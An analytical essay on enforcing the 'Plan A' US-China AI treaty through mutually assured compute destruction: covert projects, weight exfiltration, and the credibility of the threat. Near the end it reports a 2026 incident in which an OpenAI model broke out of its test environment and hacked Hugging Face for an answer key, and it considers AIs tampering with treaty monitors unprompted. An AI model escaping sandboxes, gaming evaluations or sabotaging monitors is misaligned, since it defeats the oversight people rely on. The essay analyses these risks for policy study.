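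A monitoring system that passes its first tests may also become less reliable as AI improves. Davidson doubts that monitoring can be very reliable against a determined adversary, especially one that can use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. He proposes that all AIs have safeguards against helping with such searches. He admits this would be difficult to arrange, because people who want to strengthen the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

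### Projects that nobody has declared

If audited sites hold 98.5 percent of chips, a government might still gather some of the rest into a secret project. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, quotes the scenario project's estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029.

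The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It gives such a project about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and gives the deal itself about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or becoming significantly weaker by then.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the United States carries out the policy competently, progress depends mainly on compute, few new algorithms leak to the covert project, and the project's researchers can't secretly use the AIs in legal data centers. One author says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began when an intelligence explosion was already well under way, because a secret project would then start with much better AI. He also says that team members had different intuitions about covert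 projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

If a tenfold increase in compute makes progress five times as fast, a project with one-thirtieth of the compute should be roughly 11 times slower. Work that would have taken a leading laboratory a year would take a covert project about 11 years, which fits Alexander's statement that the group expects a covert intelligence explosion to take more than a decade. If the tenfold increase only doubled the speed, however, the covert project would need less than three years. A smaller speedup from compute therefore gives governments more time to stop an open breakout but makes a hidden one more dangerous, and a rival cannot target a hidden project's data center.

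Kokotajlo uses a similar relationship to defend the plan. He argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies to get there within months. This is a good reason to worry about having no deal, but it doesn't show that a deal could contain the hidden project.

A hidden project would also have practical problems. The AI Futures Project worked through a case where the Chinese government builds one beneath a hydroelectric power station, and estimated how it would get electricity and smuggled chips. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement believed that most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a decade-long project would need a second secret supply of chips while inspectors were watching every factory.

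### No launch to detect

Unlike a missile launch, a dangerous AI project might be fully visible in the public logs without experts agreeing that it is dangerous. Kokotajlo says the group's "number one concern" is that regulators may approve something very dangerous. For instance, a company might claim to be doing harmless safety research when it is training an AI to become superintelligent.

A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement imagined how regulators might fail even without such deception. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves. Academics tell the American regulator that the AI also seems smarter and that the paper omits too much for them to reproduce the work. The agency is busy with complaints about other countries' AIs, and 50 of its 200 employees joined because of an ocean data center's harm to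 fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique.

A month later, tests hint that AIs trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against people. After another month, the agency asks the president to act, but he is occupied with a war and a conference about the fish. No event in the story is as unmistakable as a missile launch, and no single day would have been an obvious time to threaten anyone's data centers. The month between the test results and the agency's request is also about twice as long as the whole explosion that Davidson calculates for 2033.

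The reader concluded that governments could not slow progress by more than half in this way. He had more confidence in controls on chips, factories and chipmaking machines, because they are physical objects. Kokotajlo expects regulators to do better than in the story, because rival companies would study one another's logs and have a strong incentive to point out dangers. He compares this to a court in which both sides have lawyers. He admits that a significant risk of error would remain, and says people who are very afraid of it should prefer a complete shutdown. A critic in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* worries that even when the evidence appears, the people in charge can explain it away.

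One remedy is to write rules that specify what machines may do without referring to danger. For example, a rule could require a data center to run only approved models and train none. Compliance would be a question of fact, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to answer such questions. The rule would forbid some harmless research, and it might become unclear over time. The scenario's 2031 dispute concerns AI that keeps learning while people use it, so running the model and training it would be the same activity.

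### What a strike cannot destroy

A strike can destroy the chips after the violator has already copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with the weights, the accompanying software and enough suitable chips can run the model elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the files may take up terabytes but would be trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access. A portable drive can hold several terabytes.

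| Connection speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | about 2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | about 3 months |
| 10 kilobits per second | about 25 years |

Astral Codex Ten describes two Plan A measures to keep an AI from escaping: the data center's connections would be so limited that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for drives. In a breakout, the government that owns the data center would want to get the weights out, so the limits would hold only if the other country's inspectors controlled them. The inspectors would also have to make sure that there were no weights in the large amount of data that a data center with millions of customers has to send out.

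Davidson expects a violator to keep copying its weights and algorithms during a breakout, so that it would have a recent version whenever the missiles arrived. It could then continue on its chips in cold storage. Suppose the other side stops a 15-day intelligence explosion in 2033 halfway through, and the stored chips would need a year to run a whole one. The violator could finish in about six months, while a rival without copies would need the full year.

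In this example, the strike still lengthens the time the violator needs from a week to half a year, which gives other countries time to respond. But it leaves the violator six months ahead, so a failed breakout may still improve its position. The lead grows the longer the other side takes to act. With the fivefold speedup, each day of delay in 2033 adds about 25 days to the violator's lead after the strike, and in 2040 each hour of delay adds about 26 days.

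## Would the betrayed side carry out the destruction?

A government that detects a breakout in time may still choose not to destroy the violator's data centers. Tom Davidson, in his Forethought critique of Plan A, says this worries him more than slow detection or a slow strike.

Suppose the United States breaks the agreement and China finds out. If China destroys the American data centers in Mongolia, the United States will destroy the Chinese ones in Canada. If China starts racing instead, both countries keep their data centers. Destruction would be certain to do immediate and enormous harm to China's own citizens and companies. It also wouldn't win China the race, since the United States is already ahead and can copy its model weights and algorithms before the missiles arrive. Davidson concludes that China would choose destruction only if its leaders were firmly convinced that a fast intelligence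 explosion could end with AI taking over. If they are unsure and deliberate for a few days, the explosion may be finished before they decide. An American president who foresees this has little reason to fear breaking the agreement.

In a nuclear standoff, the United States doesn't attack Russia because it fears Russia would attack in return. Under MACD, the same fear of retaliation would stop China from destroying American data centers, even though the deal requires China to destroy them if the United States breaks it. China would still have all its data centers when it had to decide, so it would have more to lose by acting than a country whose cities had already been destroyed. The closest nuclear parallel is the American promise to protect Europe's cities at the risk of its own.

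Davidson also expects a violator to be ready to destroy its rival's data centers as soon as the rival discovers the breakout. If the violator destroyed China's data centers, China would have nothing left to save and could fire freely. A shrewd violator would leave them standing, because they give China a reason not to act.

### Who gains from starting over

Destruction would also change the balance between the two countries. Each would fall back on its cold storage, which matches the compute it had before the deal, when the United States was far ahead. Davidson gives these shares of the world's compute, based on the scenario:

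| | United States | China | Rest of the world | China compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2040, under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% | about 1 to 2 |
| After destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1 to 10 |

Under the AI Futures Project's fivefold estimate, China would need about one and a half times as long as the United States to complete an intelligence explosion if both kept their data centers, and five times as long with only stored chips.

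China's fall might be smaller than this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025, close to Davidson's figure. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a separate scenario project, puts China's present share at about 11 percent. It assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent and the United States a little under 70 percent. If the stored chips matched those 2031 shares, destruction would leave China at a ratio of about 1 to 5 with the United States.

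The United States has the opposite incentive. If China broke out, destruction would restore the large lead that the United States had given up under the deal. Davidson also thinks that if neither side destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today, which gives the United States another reason to carry out the destruction. MACD may therefore restrain China better than it restrains the United States.

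The two governments could correct this by agreeing on a different ratio for the stored chips. If the reserves matched the 2040 shares, enforcing the deal would not reduce China's share. But the United States would have to accept in advance that it would not regain its old lead.

Davidson's figures for the aftermath also assume that every other country loses its new data centers. At his growth rates, the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as before the deal. If the United States and China destroyed only each other's data centers, the rest of the world would have more than 5,000 times as much compute as the United States. The betrayed side would have to get other countries' data centers destroyed too, or let those countries take the lead.

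### Stopping halfway

To keep the violator from rebuilding, the betrayed side would also have to destroy the violator's chip plants and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson thinks it unlikely that either government would do this.

The execution condition from the earlier model shows where a government might stop. Destruction is worth attempting if the harm to the government carrying it out is less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by its chance of working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that destroying the data centers does 60 units of harm to each side and has a 50 percent chance of ending the breakout. Destroying the plants and robots as well adds 90 units of harm and raises the chance of success to 90 percent. With the earlier values for subordination and catastrophe, the betrayed side would destroy the data centers if it put the risk of catastrophe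 above about 7 percent, and the plants and robots too if it put the risk above about 18 percent. Between those figures, it would destroy only the data centers, which would do great damage but leave the violator able to rebuild.

### When enforcement would be worth it

Davidson makes enforcement depend on the betrayed government's fear of uncontrolled AI, but that government may also carry out the destruction to avoid living under the winner. If its loss from subordination were 250 in the example instead of 50, it would destroy the data centers, the plants and the robots even if it thought AI was perfectly safe.

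That assumes destruction would prevent subordination, but China would still be far behind the United States afterward. China would gain time, however. With its stored chips, the United States would need perhaps a year rather than hours to finish an intelligence explosion, and China could use that year to negotiate, find allies or threaten the remaining chips. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI gets more from the delay, because a slower explosion is also less dangerous.

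Racing also becomes less attractive to the betrayed side the further ahead the violator is. In the earlier model, at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the betrayed side preferred destruction unless it had at least a 31 percent chance of catching up. China's chance might well be smaller than that if it discovered an explosion halfway through. But if destruction meant a loss of 150 instead of 60, China would rather race whatever its chance of catching up.

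A threat can also deter even if it might not be carried out. Suppose monitors detect 80 percent of breakouts and the other numbers stay the same. The table shows how likely a potential violator must think the other side is to respond to a detected breakout for the threat to deter.

| What the other side would destroy | Chance of a response that deters at a 2% risk of catastrophe | Chance of a response that deters at a 10% risk |
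|---|---|---|
| Data centers only | no chance is high enough | 71% |
| Data centers, chip plants and robots | 58% | 24% |

At a 10 percent risk, a one-in-four chance of total destruction would be enough to sustain the deal. By the calculation above, a cool-headed government would then destroy only the data centers. But a president could not be sure that frightened leaders on the betrayed side would be cool-headed, or that they would put the risk at only 10 percent. Davidson's objection is strongest if everyone thinks the risk is around 2 percent, because the deal then needs a much firmer threat and the betrayed side has much less reason to carry it out.

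### How the authors reply

Daniel Kokotajlo answered the objection in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on July 27 and 28, 2026. He agreed that the losses would be huge and said that they should be. He doesn't want governments "deleting each other's compute left and right" over a trade dispute. He thinks a major power would accept the losses if it expected to be conquered or to lose control of AI, and would otherwise bargain.

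He also described how the threat could fail. A new, very pro-AI president takes office after several years of real progress on safety. American companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely, and they start letting AIs improve themselves. Other governments are not convinced, but they think the danger will probably never arrive, and they may be "too chicken" to wreck the world economy over it. The United States goes ahead, betting that they won't carry out the threat.

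Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present race, because the world would have had years to study the problem and the other governments would have judged the risk fairly low. But those governments decide based on the risk they perceive, and he admits that the safety case might be wrong. If it is, the compute built under the deal would make the explosion much faster than it would have been without the deal.

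In Kokotajlo's example, the president acts openly, so other governments can argue and prepare before the explosion begins. The violator in Davidson's example hides its work, so its rivals may have only days or hours to make the same decision.

In a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, recorded on August 3, Kokotajlo called MACD a fail-safe and said that Plan A could go ahead without it, though at greater risk. If the deal broke down, he thought frightened governments might plausibly fire missiles at each other's data centers whether or not a treaty provided for it. He wants MACD to let them destroy the data centers with less risk of starting a world war. Davidson, by contrast, worries that governments will destroy too little.

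In both interviews, Kokotajlo also said that the owners of the data centers would probably wreck their own chips to keep them from an invader, so China might only need to send troops across the Mongolian border. The post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the scenario's authors, defends the choice of sites more fully. It argues that both sides would be less likely to bother destroying the data centers if they were far from the rival's territory. Nearby sites make an attack easier, but they don't change the main reason not to attack, which is that the United States can take the Chinese data centers in Canada just as easily.

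### Would the will to enforce last?

A deal meant to last until 2040 has to survive several American elections. Davidson expects presidents to change and public support for a slowdown to fade. Companies would also lobby against the destruction. He says Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy to be orders of magnitude greater.

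The scenario's own estimate is a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or badly weakens in its first ten years. If the danger is constant, that is about 7 percent a year, or 24 percent in each four-year presidential term. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of the scenario, puts the risk from covert projects at around 20 percent and calls breakdown the bigger and more neglected problem.

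The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, around ten of which began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in one of these, the players restricted compute without making research public, and learned little about safety in several years. A new administration then removed the limits, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. He recalled something similar happening roughly twice. These games show that people playing a new government find the choice natural, but ten games with invited players can't establish how often real governments would do the same.

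A new American president could make an American breakout more likely and American enforcement less likely, while leaving China as willing to enforce the deal as before. The danger is greater if the same news, such as apparent progress on safety, persuades both governments to relax. If the deal breaks down for another reason, such as a war over Taiwan, enforcement might be easier because the two countries would already be fighting and would have less trade to protect.

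### Taking the decision away from people

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the days of deliberation and the temptation to hold back. If the systems destroyed everything in the example above, a violator would face a 72 percent chance of being stopped, which is enough to deter it even at a 2 percent risk of catastrophe.

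An automated system could attack by mistake, which is why Soviet planners kept officers in charge of Perimeter. If each country's system had a 1 percent chance a year of going off by mistake, the chance of at least one false attack in ten years would be about 18 percent. By the late 2030s, such an attack could destroy most of the economy. The governments would also be giving AIs control of missiles under a treaty they had signed because they didn't trust advanced AI. And lobbyists or a new president could have the system switched off long before any breakout.

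Continue messages allow a milder kind of automation. The treaty could require inspectors to approve each new message, so the violator's chips would shut down if a government could not decide what to do. A mistake would interrupt computing for some days rather than destroy an economy. This works only if the violator has not disabled the mechanism, so governments would still face the hard decision about using missiles against the most determined violators.

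### Smaller penalties

For research that is worrying but not terrifying, Kokotajlo suggests ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs, extra export controls or exclusion from the Olympics. A government can impose these penalties without ruining itself, so its rivals will believe that it might. But the penalties are too weak to stop a breakout. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a successful breakout was worth 80 in the earlier model and compliance 40, so even a penalty that was sure to be imposed would have to lower the violator's payoff by more than 40. Tariffs also take months to hurt, while a breakout in 2033 might take two weeks.

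Governments could instead withhold continue messages from some chips. By the fivefold estimate, shutting down half of a violator's compute would stretch a 15-day explosion to about 24 days, and shutting down 90 percent would stretch it to 75. If the violator responded by cutting the other side's compute by the same share, the two countries would keep roughly the same compute ratio, so China would not fall to a tenth of the American level. Partial cuts would gain time for negotiation but would not end a breakout.

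### Leaving less to destroy

The remaining remedy is to build less in the first place, as in Davidson's proposal to freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. The betrayed side would have less to lose by enforcing the deal, and failing to enforce it would do less harm. He notes that this harm depends on how dangerous the default path is. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would add little risk. If the risk were 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make things much worse.

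Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. He still prefers to add hardware, partly because new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of existing ones to break safety methods. Extra hardware also makes it practical to use safer designs that need more computing. If a safer design needed ten times as much, a world still building data centers could make up the difference in a year or two, while a world that had stopped would have to work ten times more slowly.

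A reader of Forethought's essay objected that software progress is also harder to predict and govern, since someone might discover a method that learns from far less data. For the related problem of leaks, Davidson proposes favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software and chips together so that the best programs run badly on a secret project's hardware.

A freeze would also make enforcement harder. MACD covers only data centers built after the deal. If none were built, all the compute would stay where it is now, mostly in the United States and China. Punishing a breakout by force would then mean striking American or Chinese territory.

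*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* suggests a way to reduce the losses without a freeze. Over the years, the two countries could add useful but not dangerous things to their protected reserves, such as large numbers of chips that can run only a safer model, whose weights are built in. Hospitals and factories could then keep using AI after the other data centers were destroyed, and a government deciding whether to enforce the deal would no longer have to choose between accepting a dangerous rival and collapsing its own economy.

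## Could the agreement cause a crisis or be used as a weapon?

Davidson worries that governments will destroy too little when someone breaks the agreement, but they might also destroy data centers when nobody has broken it. The power to shut down or blow up a rival's data centers would be useful in disputes unrelated to superintelligence, and a government could also use it by mistake.

### When one side has less to lose

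In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's author points out that mutual destruction may not hurt both sides equally. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could sign the agreement, trigger the destruction and then dominate a weakened United States. American officials who foresaw this would refuse to sign.

Suppose the United States produces 120 units of output a year and China produces 100. Losing all the exposed data centers would reduce US output by 30 percent and China's by 10 percent.

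| | Output before | Output after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| China | 100 | 90 | 10 |

China is poorer than before, but it has gone from 20 behind to 6 ahead. A government that cared only about its people's income would never choose this, but one that also cared about its rank might. It would give up 10 in output to shift the gap by 26, which is a gain if it values each point of the gap at more than about 0.38 of a point of its own output. If both countries lost 20 percent, the gap would shift by only 4, and each point would have to be worth more than 5 points of output. Governments probably care more about the gap when they expect a war, so an agreement that was stable in a quiet year might not be stable during a crisis over Taiwan.

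The less dependent side would also have an advantage in disputes short of destruction. In a quarrel worth 6 to each side, Ellsberg's formula for critical risk implies that China would stand firm up to a 38 percent chance of mutual destruction, and the United States only up to 14 percent. With equal losses of 20 percent, the figures would be 23 and 20 percent, and neither side could easily bully the other.

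The 30 and 10 percent figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. There are signs of heavy American dependence. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the biggest American technology companies will spend about 2 percent of the country's GDP on computing clusters this year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes how a glitch at one AWS data center in Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government work in October 2025.

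Output is also only one measure of power. With the cold storage that Plan A allows, the United States would come out of the destruction with ten times China's compute. An American government that feared losing its lead in AI could therefore be the one tempted to invent a breach. But Davidson notes in his Forethought critique that China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. He thinks China could well end up dominant, given its industrial strength. Each government could therefore have a reason to want the destruction and would know that the other could too.

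One remedy is to let the more dependent country keep more of its everyday computing out of the other's reach, until both expect similar losses. But this reduces the penalty for a violation. In the earlier model, at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, if a violator's loss fell from 60 to 20, the chance of being stopped would have to rise from 29 to 40 percent to deter it. Inspectors would also have to make sure the protected chips were useless for a breakout.

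### No way to settle a dispute

The two governments may also disagree about the AI rules, and under Plan A the practices that the nations ban would depend largely on bargaining power. The critical essay asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and contrasts it with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure exists to keep the stronger party from simply getting its way.

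The author doubts that the missing procedure would be easy to add. The United States and China would tie every vote between them, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo's team replied that transparency and MACD would improve on the present even without such a procedure. The essay's author answered that putting one's economy at a rival's mercy is a definite danger, while the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain. Beijing might worry, for example, that an unstable American president would use a quick and bloodless weapon on impulse. Because experts will disagree about whether a dangerous AI project is under way, officials may expect the destruction to happen for some other reason.

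The team's reply is more convincing the more dangerous one thinks AI is. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not in the present race, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. If the deal cut the risk from 50 to 15 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of 350 in the earlier model, which counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. The deal would then be worth accepting even if someone were certain to misuse MACD, which the model counts as a loss of 60. An official who thought the deal would cut the risk only from 2 to 1 percent would expect it to prevent a loss of 10, and should refuse it if the chance of misuse were above 17 percent.

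A government could do some financial damage just by hinting that it might destroy data centers. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement doubted that markets would react well to a plan to put every data center in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing. If American data centers there were worth $1 trillion, a hint from Beijing that raised the perceived chance of their destruction from 1 to 5 percent would reduce their value by about $40 billion.

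The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, would start with narrow obligations and concessions that either side can reverse, and add third-party dispute resolution, crisis hotlines and withdrawal periods. But a panel that takes a month to rule would be too slow to deal with an intelligence explosion that takes two weeks. The treaty could require both countries to halt their exposed chips while the panel considers a complaint, though either country could then complain just to do the other some economic harm. In the earlier example, each week of halted computing would cost the United States about 0.6 percent of a year's output and China 0.2 percent. Limiting the number of complaints would help, but a country might have none left when it found a real violation.

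Withdrawal raises a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. If MACD had no lawful exit, a government that wanted to leave would have to break it. But six months' notice, which the ABM Treaty allowed, would be long enough for a dozen intelligence explosions at the speed Davidson calculates for 2033, so a departing country would first have to give up the compute it had built under the deal. Leaving would then hurt almost as much as being punished, and some governments would refuse to join.

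### Hostages that the holder wants

Friedman thinks vulnerable data centers could invite preemptive attacks and seizure. Nuclear submarines can wait out an attack, but he argues that these data centers would put their owners under "use-it-or-lose-it pressures".

This is only partly right about preemption, because under MACD a country retaliates with missiles, not with its data centers. If China's missiles are safe, the United States cannot save its data centers in Mongolia by destroying the Chinese ones in Canada first. Striking first therefore gains little, which is what crisis stability requires. The treaty should protect each side's launchers while leaving the data centers exposed. Protecting the launchers would be expensive, and neighboring countries might see the protected missiles as a threat.

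But an owner can also use a data center to break out, and the fear of losing it is a reason to do so soon. In the earlier model with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, compliance is worth 40, a successful breakout 80 and the loss of the data centers −60. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will destroy its data centers next month whether or not it complies, while a breakout would take two weeks. Compliance is then worth only 10 (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60), and the chance of stopping a breakout must exceed 50 percent to deter it, up from 29 percent. A rumor of an attack could thus cause the violation the agreement was meant to prevent.

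To calm that fear, the two governments could agree always to cut off continue messages first and to fire missiles only if the chips kept running. An owner would then expect a warning and a chance to explain. But this would delay the missiles. If each message let the chips run for 24 hours, a violator in 2040 could finish a 14-hour explosion before the first missile was launched.

Seizure is a danger because data centers contain AI chips, which both countries are racing to accumulate. A good hostage is worth little to its holder, so data centers are poor hostages. The agreement would leave the chips undefended next to the country most eager to have them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some of the most widely used AI chips are portable enough to smuggle.

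The country with fewer data centers would have more to gain from seizing the other's. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. If each country captured the other's data centers intact, China would end up with 35 percent and the United States with 20.

Continue messages would not stop China from using American chips it seized in Mongolia, because those chips need messages from China, which it could keep sending. The remedy is to make every chip require messages from its owner as well as from the rival, so that the owner could shut down stolen chips from home. But a fault in either government's equipment would then stop the chips, and the captor would have plenty of time to remove the mechanism. Explosive charges set off by the owner would disable the chips permanently, but they would bring back the problems of Taiwan's chip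 plants, including the chance of accidentally blowing up a country's main industry.

### A break-in that no government ordered

Davidson expects a violator to start by undermining the monitoring equipment. An AI system might do the same without any government knowing. In a 2026 incident that Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment. It then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for an answer key.

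If a model like this broke into Chinese monitoring equipment in Mongolia, China would see an American system tampering with its inspections, as it would in the first stage of a breakout. If the model's owner took nine days to establish that its own AI was responsible, an intelligence explosion in 2033 would be more than halfway finished by then, according to Davidson's figures.

China would have to estimate how likely it was that Washington had ordered the break-in. Suppose, for illustration, that governments order such tampering in 1 percent of years and AI systems do it on their own in 10 percent. Then a government would be behind about one alarm in eleven, or 9 percent. In the earlier table on sabotage, a government that saw a 10 percent risk of catastrophe needed 46 percent confidence before accepting a loss of 60, and 8 percent before accepting a loss of 10. At 9 percent, China would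 therefore stop sending messages but not launch its missiles.

A powerful AI loose in a data center is dangerous whether or not a president ordered it, so China would have reason to shut it down without knowing who was responsible. Knowing who was responsible matters more for later steps, such as missile strikes and demands for compensation, because those punish a government.

Frequent accidents would also protect real violators. If AI systems tampered with the equipment in 20 percent of years, fewer than one alarm in twenty would come from a deliberate violation, and even a cutoff might no longer seem worthwhile. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* warns that the people in charge may explain away a real alarm, and a history of harmless break-ins would make that easier.

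The treaty could hold each government responsible for whatever its companies' AI systems do. A violator could not then escape punishment by blaming a rogue AI, and every government would have a strong reason to supervise its companies. But a country could lose days of computing over an accident it had tried to prevent. A third country might also stage a break-in to set the two against each other, as Burns feared one might do with a nuclear attack. Joint investigators with immediate access to both sides' records could catch some of these tricks. Their access would expose company secrets, though, and Friedman points out that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

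### When a third power catches up

MACD is simplest with two countries. If Europe split its data centers between sites near the United States and sites near China, the United States would have to trust China to help stop a European breakout. Worse, Davidson adds, China and Europe could break out together, and the United States could not stop them.

Destroying half of Europe's compute would not be enough, since it would only stretch a 15-day explosion to about 24 days. Europe could meanwhile offer China a share of the results in return for leaving the other half alone. China would have to weigh that offer against the enormous losses from enforcing the agreement.

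Continue messages could solve part of the problem, since they work at any distance. If every European chip needed messages from both Washington and Beijing, either government could shut it down alone. But mistaken or spiteful cutoffs would become more likely as more powers joined. Suppose each power has a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly cutting off each of the others.

| Powers | Possible cutoffs | Chance of at least one wrongful cutoff in a year |
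|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 6 | 11% |
| 5 | 20 | 33% |

Scott Alexander imagines the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He thinks their participation is not strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. That may be true when the deal begins, but by 2040 the scenario gives them 45 percent of the world's compute, more than either superpower, and they would probably want real votes. The critical essay predicts that China would resist any arrangement in which democracies could outvote it.

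The host countries have interests too. Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. The Brookings paper, which covers American data centers abroad in general, warns that a host government may have legal power to make companies hand over data or change how they operate, and that it can use its position as leverage in diplomatic disputes. It adds that moving out would be expensive. A country that hosted nearly all American data centers would have extraordinary leverage. Mongolia could raise taxes or delay inspectors, and it would have good reason to object to missiles landing among its power plants and workers. Canada would have to accept that its closest ally might one day bomb its territory.

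Plan A could make the hosts full parties to the treaty, with guaranteed compensation and fixed rules for inspectors. It could also spread the data centers over several countries so that none had too much leverage. But each new party would bring its own demands, and a larger number of sites would be harder to destroy quickly.

### Many hands on the switch

Multi-sovereign deterrence, an extension of MAIM, would spread enforcement power among many states. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced compute in a few remote sites and supervise the work there. It could respond to minor violations by restricting a country's access to the best AI models. Member states could also switch off computing facilities if a large minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, voted to do so. As a last resort, any state with suitable missiles could strike a site on its own, even if a hostile group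 had captured the international body.

The minority vote addresses Davidson's European case, because no two powers could shield a violation by refusing to act. It also makes enforcement depend less on one government's willingness to act. Suppose ten members decide independently, and each has a 40 percent chance of voting to stop a real violation and a 5 percent chance of voting to stop harmless work after a false alarm.

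| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real violation | Chance of stopping harmless work after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 40% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |
| 6 | 17% | almost none |

Requiring three votes would work much better than either extreme. But governments do not decide independently. If three of the ten were allies who always voted together, they could halt anyone's computing whenever their leader wished, and the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be at least 5 percent. Requiring votes from more than one alliance would fix that, though it would also let an alliance shield its own members.

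The larger drawback is the power of the international body, which would control most of the world's best AI. Its founders would have to limit what it could do with that AI and give members a way to dismiss its leaders. The United States would also have to give up more of its lead than under Plan A, because members would eventually divide compute partly by population and need. The right to strike alone is meant to protect against a faction taking control of the body, but it would also let a single frightened government attack any site.
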